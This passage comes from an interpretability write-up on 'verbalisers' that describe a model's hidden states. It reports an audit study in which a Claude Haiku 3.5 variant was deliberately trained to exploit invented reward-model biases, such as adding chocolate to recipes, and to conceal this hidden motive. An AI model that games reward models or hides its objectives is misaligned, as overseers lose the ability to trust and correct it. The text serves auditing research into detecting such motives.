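The verbaliser's existing knowledge is the second source of false readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose developers had given it a hidden motive. The developers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score AI systems' answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this.

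Descriptions of the altered model's hidden states mentioned biases in reward models, and sometimes the Oxford study by name, even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" The verbaliser can't have got this information from the prompt. But it started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already held traces of the invented documents, and it could have supplied the study's name from those.

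A difference between layers is evidence against the simplest form of that explanation, in which the verbaliser's own knowledge is enough. A verbaliser trained on hidden states from just before the middle of the network mentioned biases in reward models. Those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through didn't, though they often mentioned individual biases such as the one about chocolate. The comparison isn't conclusive, because separate training runs can differ for other reasons, and mentions of reward models also rose and fell during a single run for unknown reasons.

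The verbaliser's descriptions could help an auditor find out whether a model has a hidden motive even if they came from the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than the hidden states, because that knowledge came from the model. AI agents that could use the descriptions found the motive without access to the training data, while agents that used SAE features instead did not find it reliably. The source matters more for a claim about one reply. To show that the model added chocolate to a recipe because of the supposed bias, researchers would have to find information about the bias in the hidden states behind that reply and show that altering this information changes the recipe.
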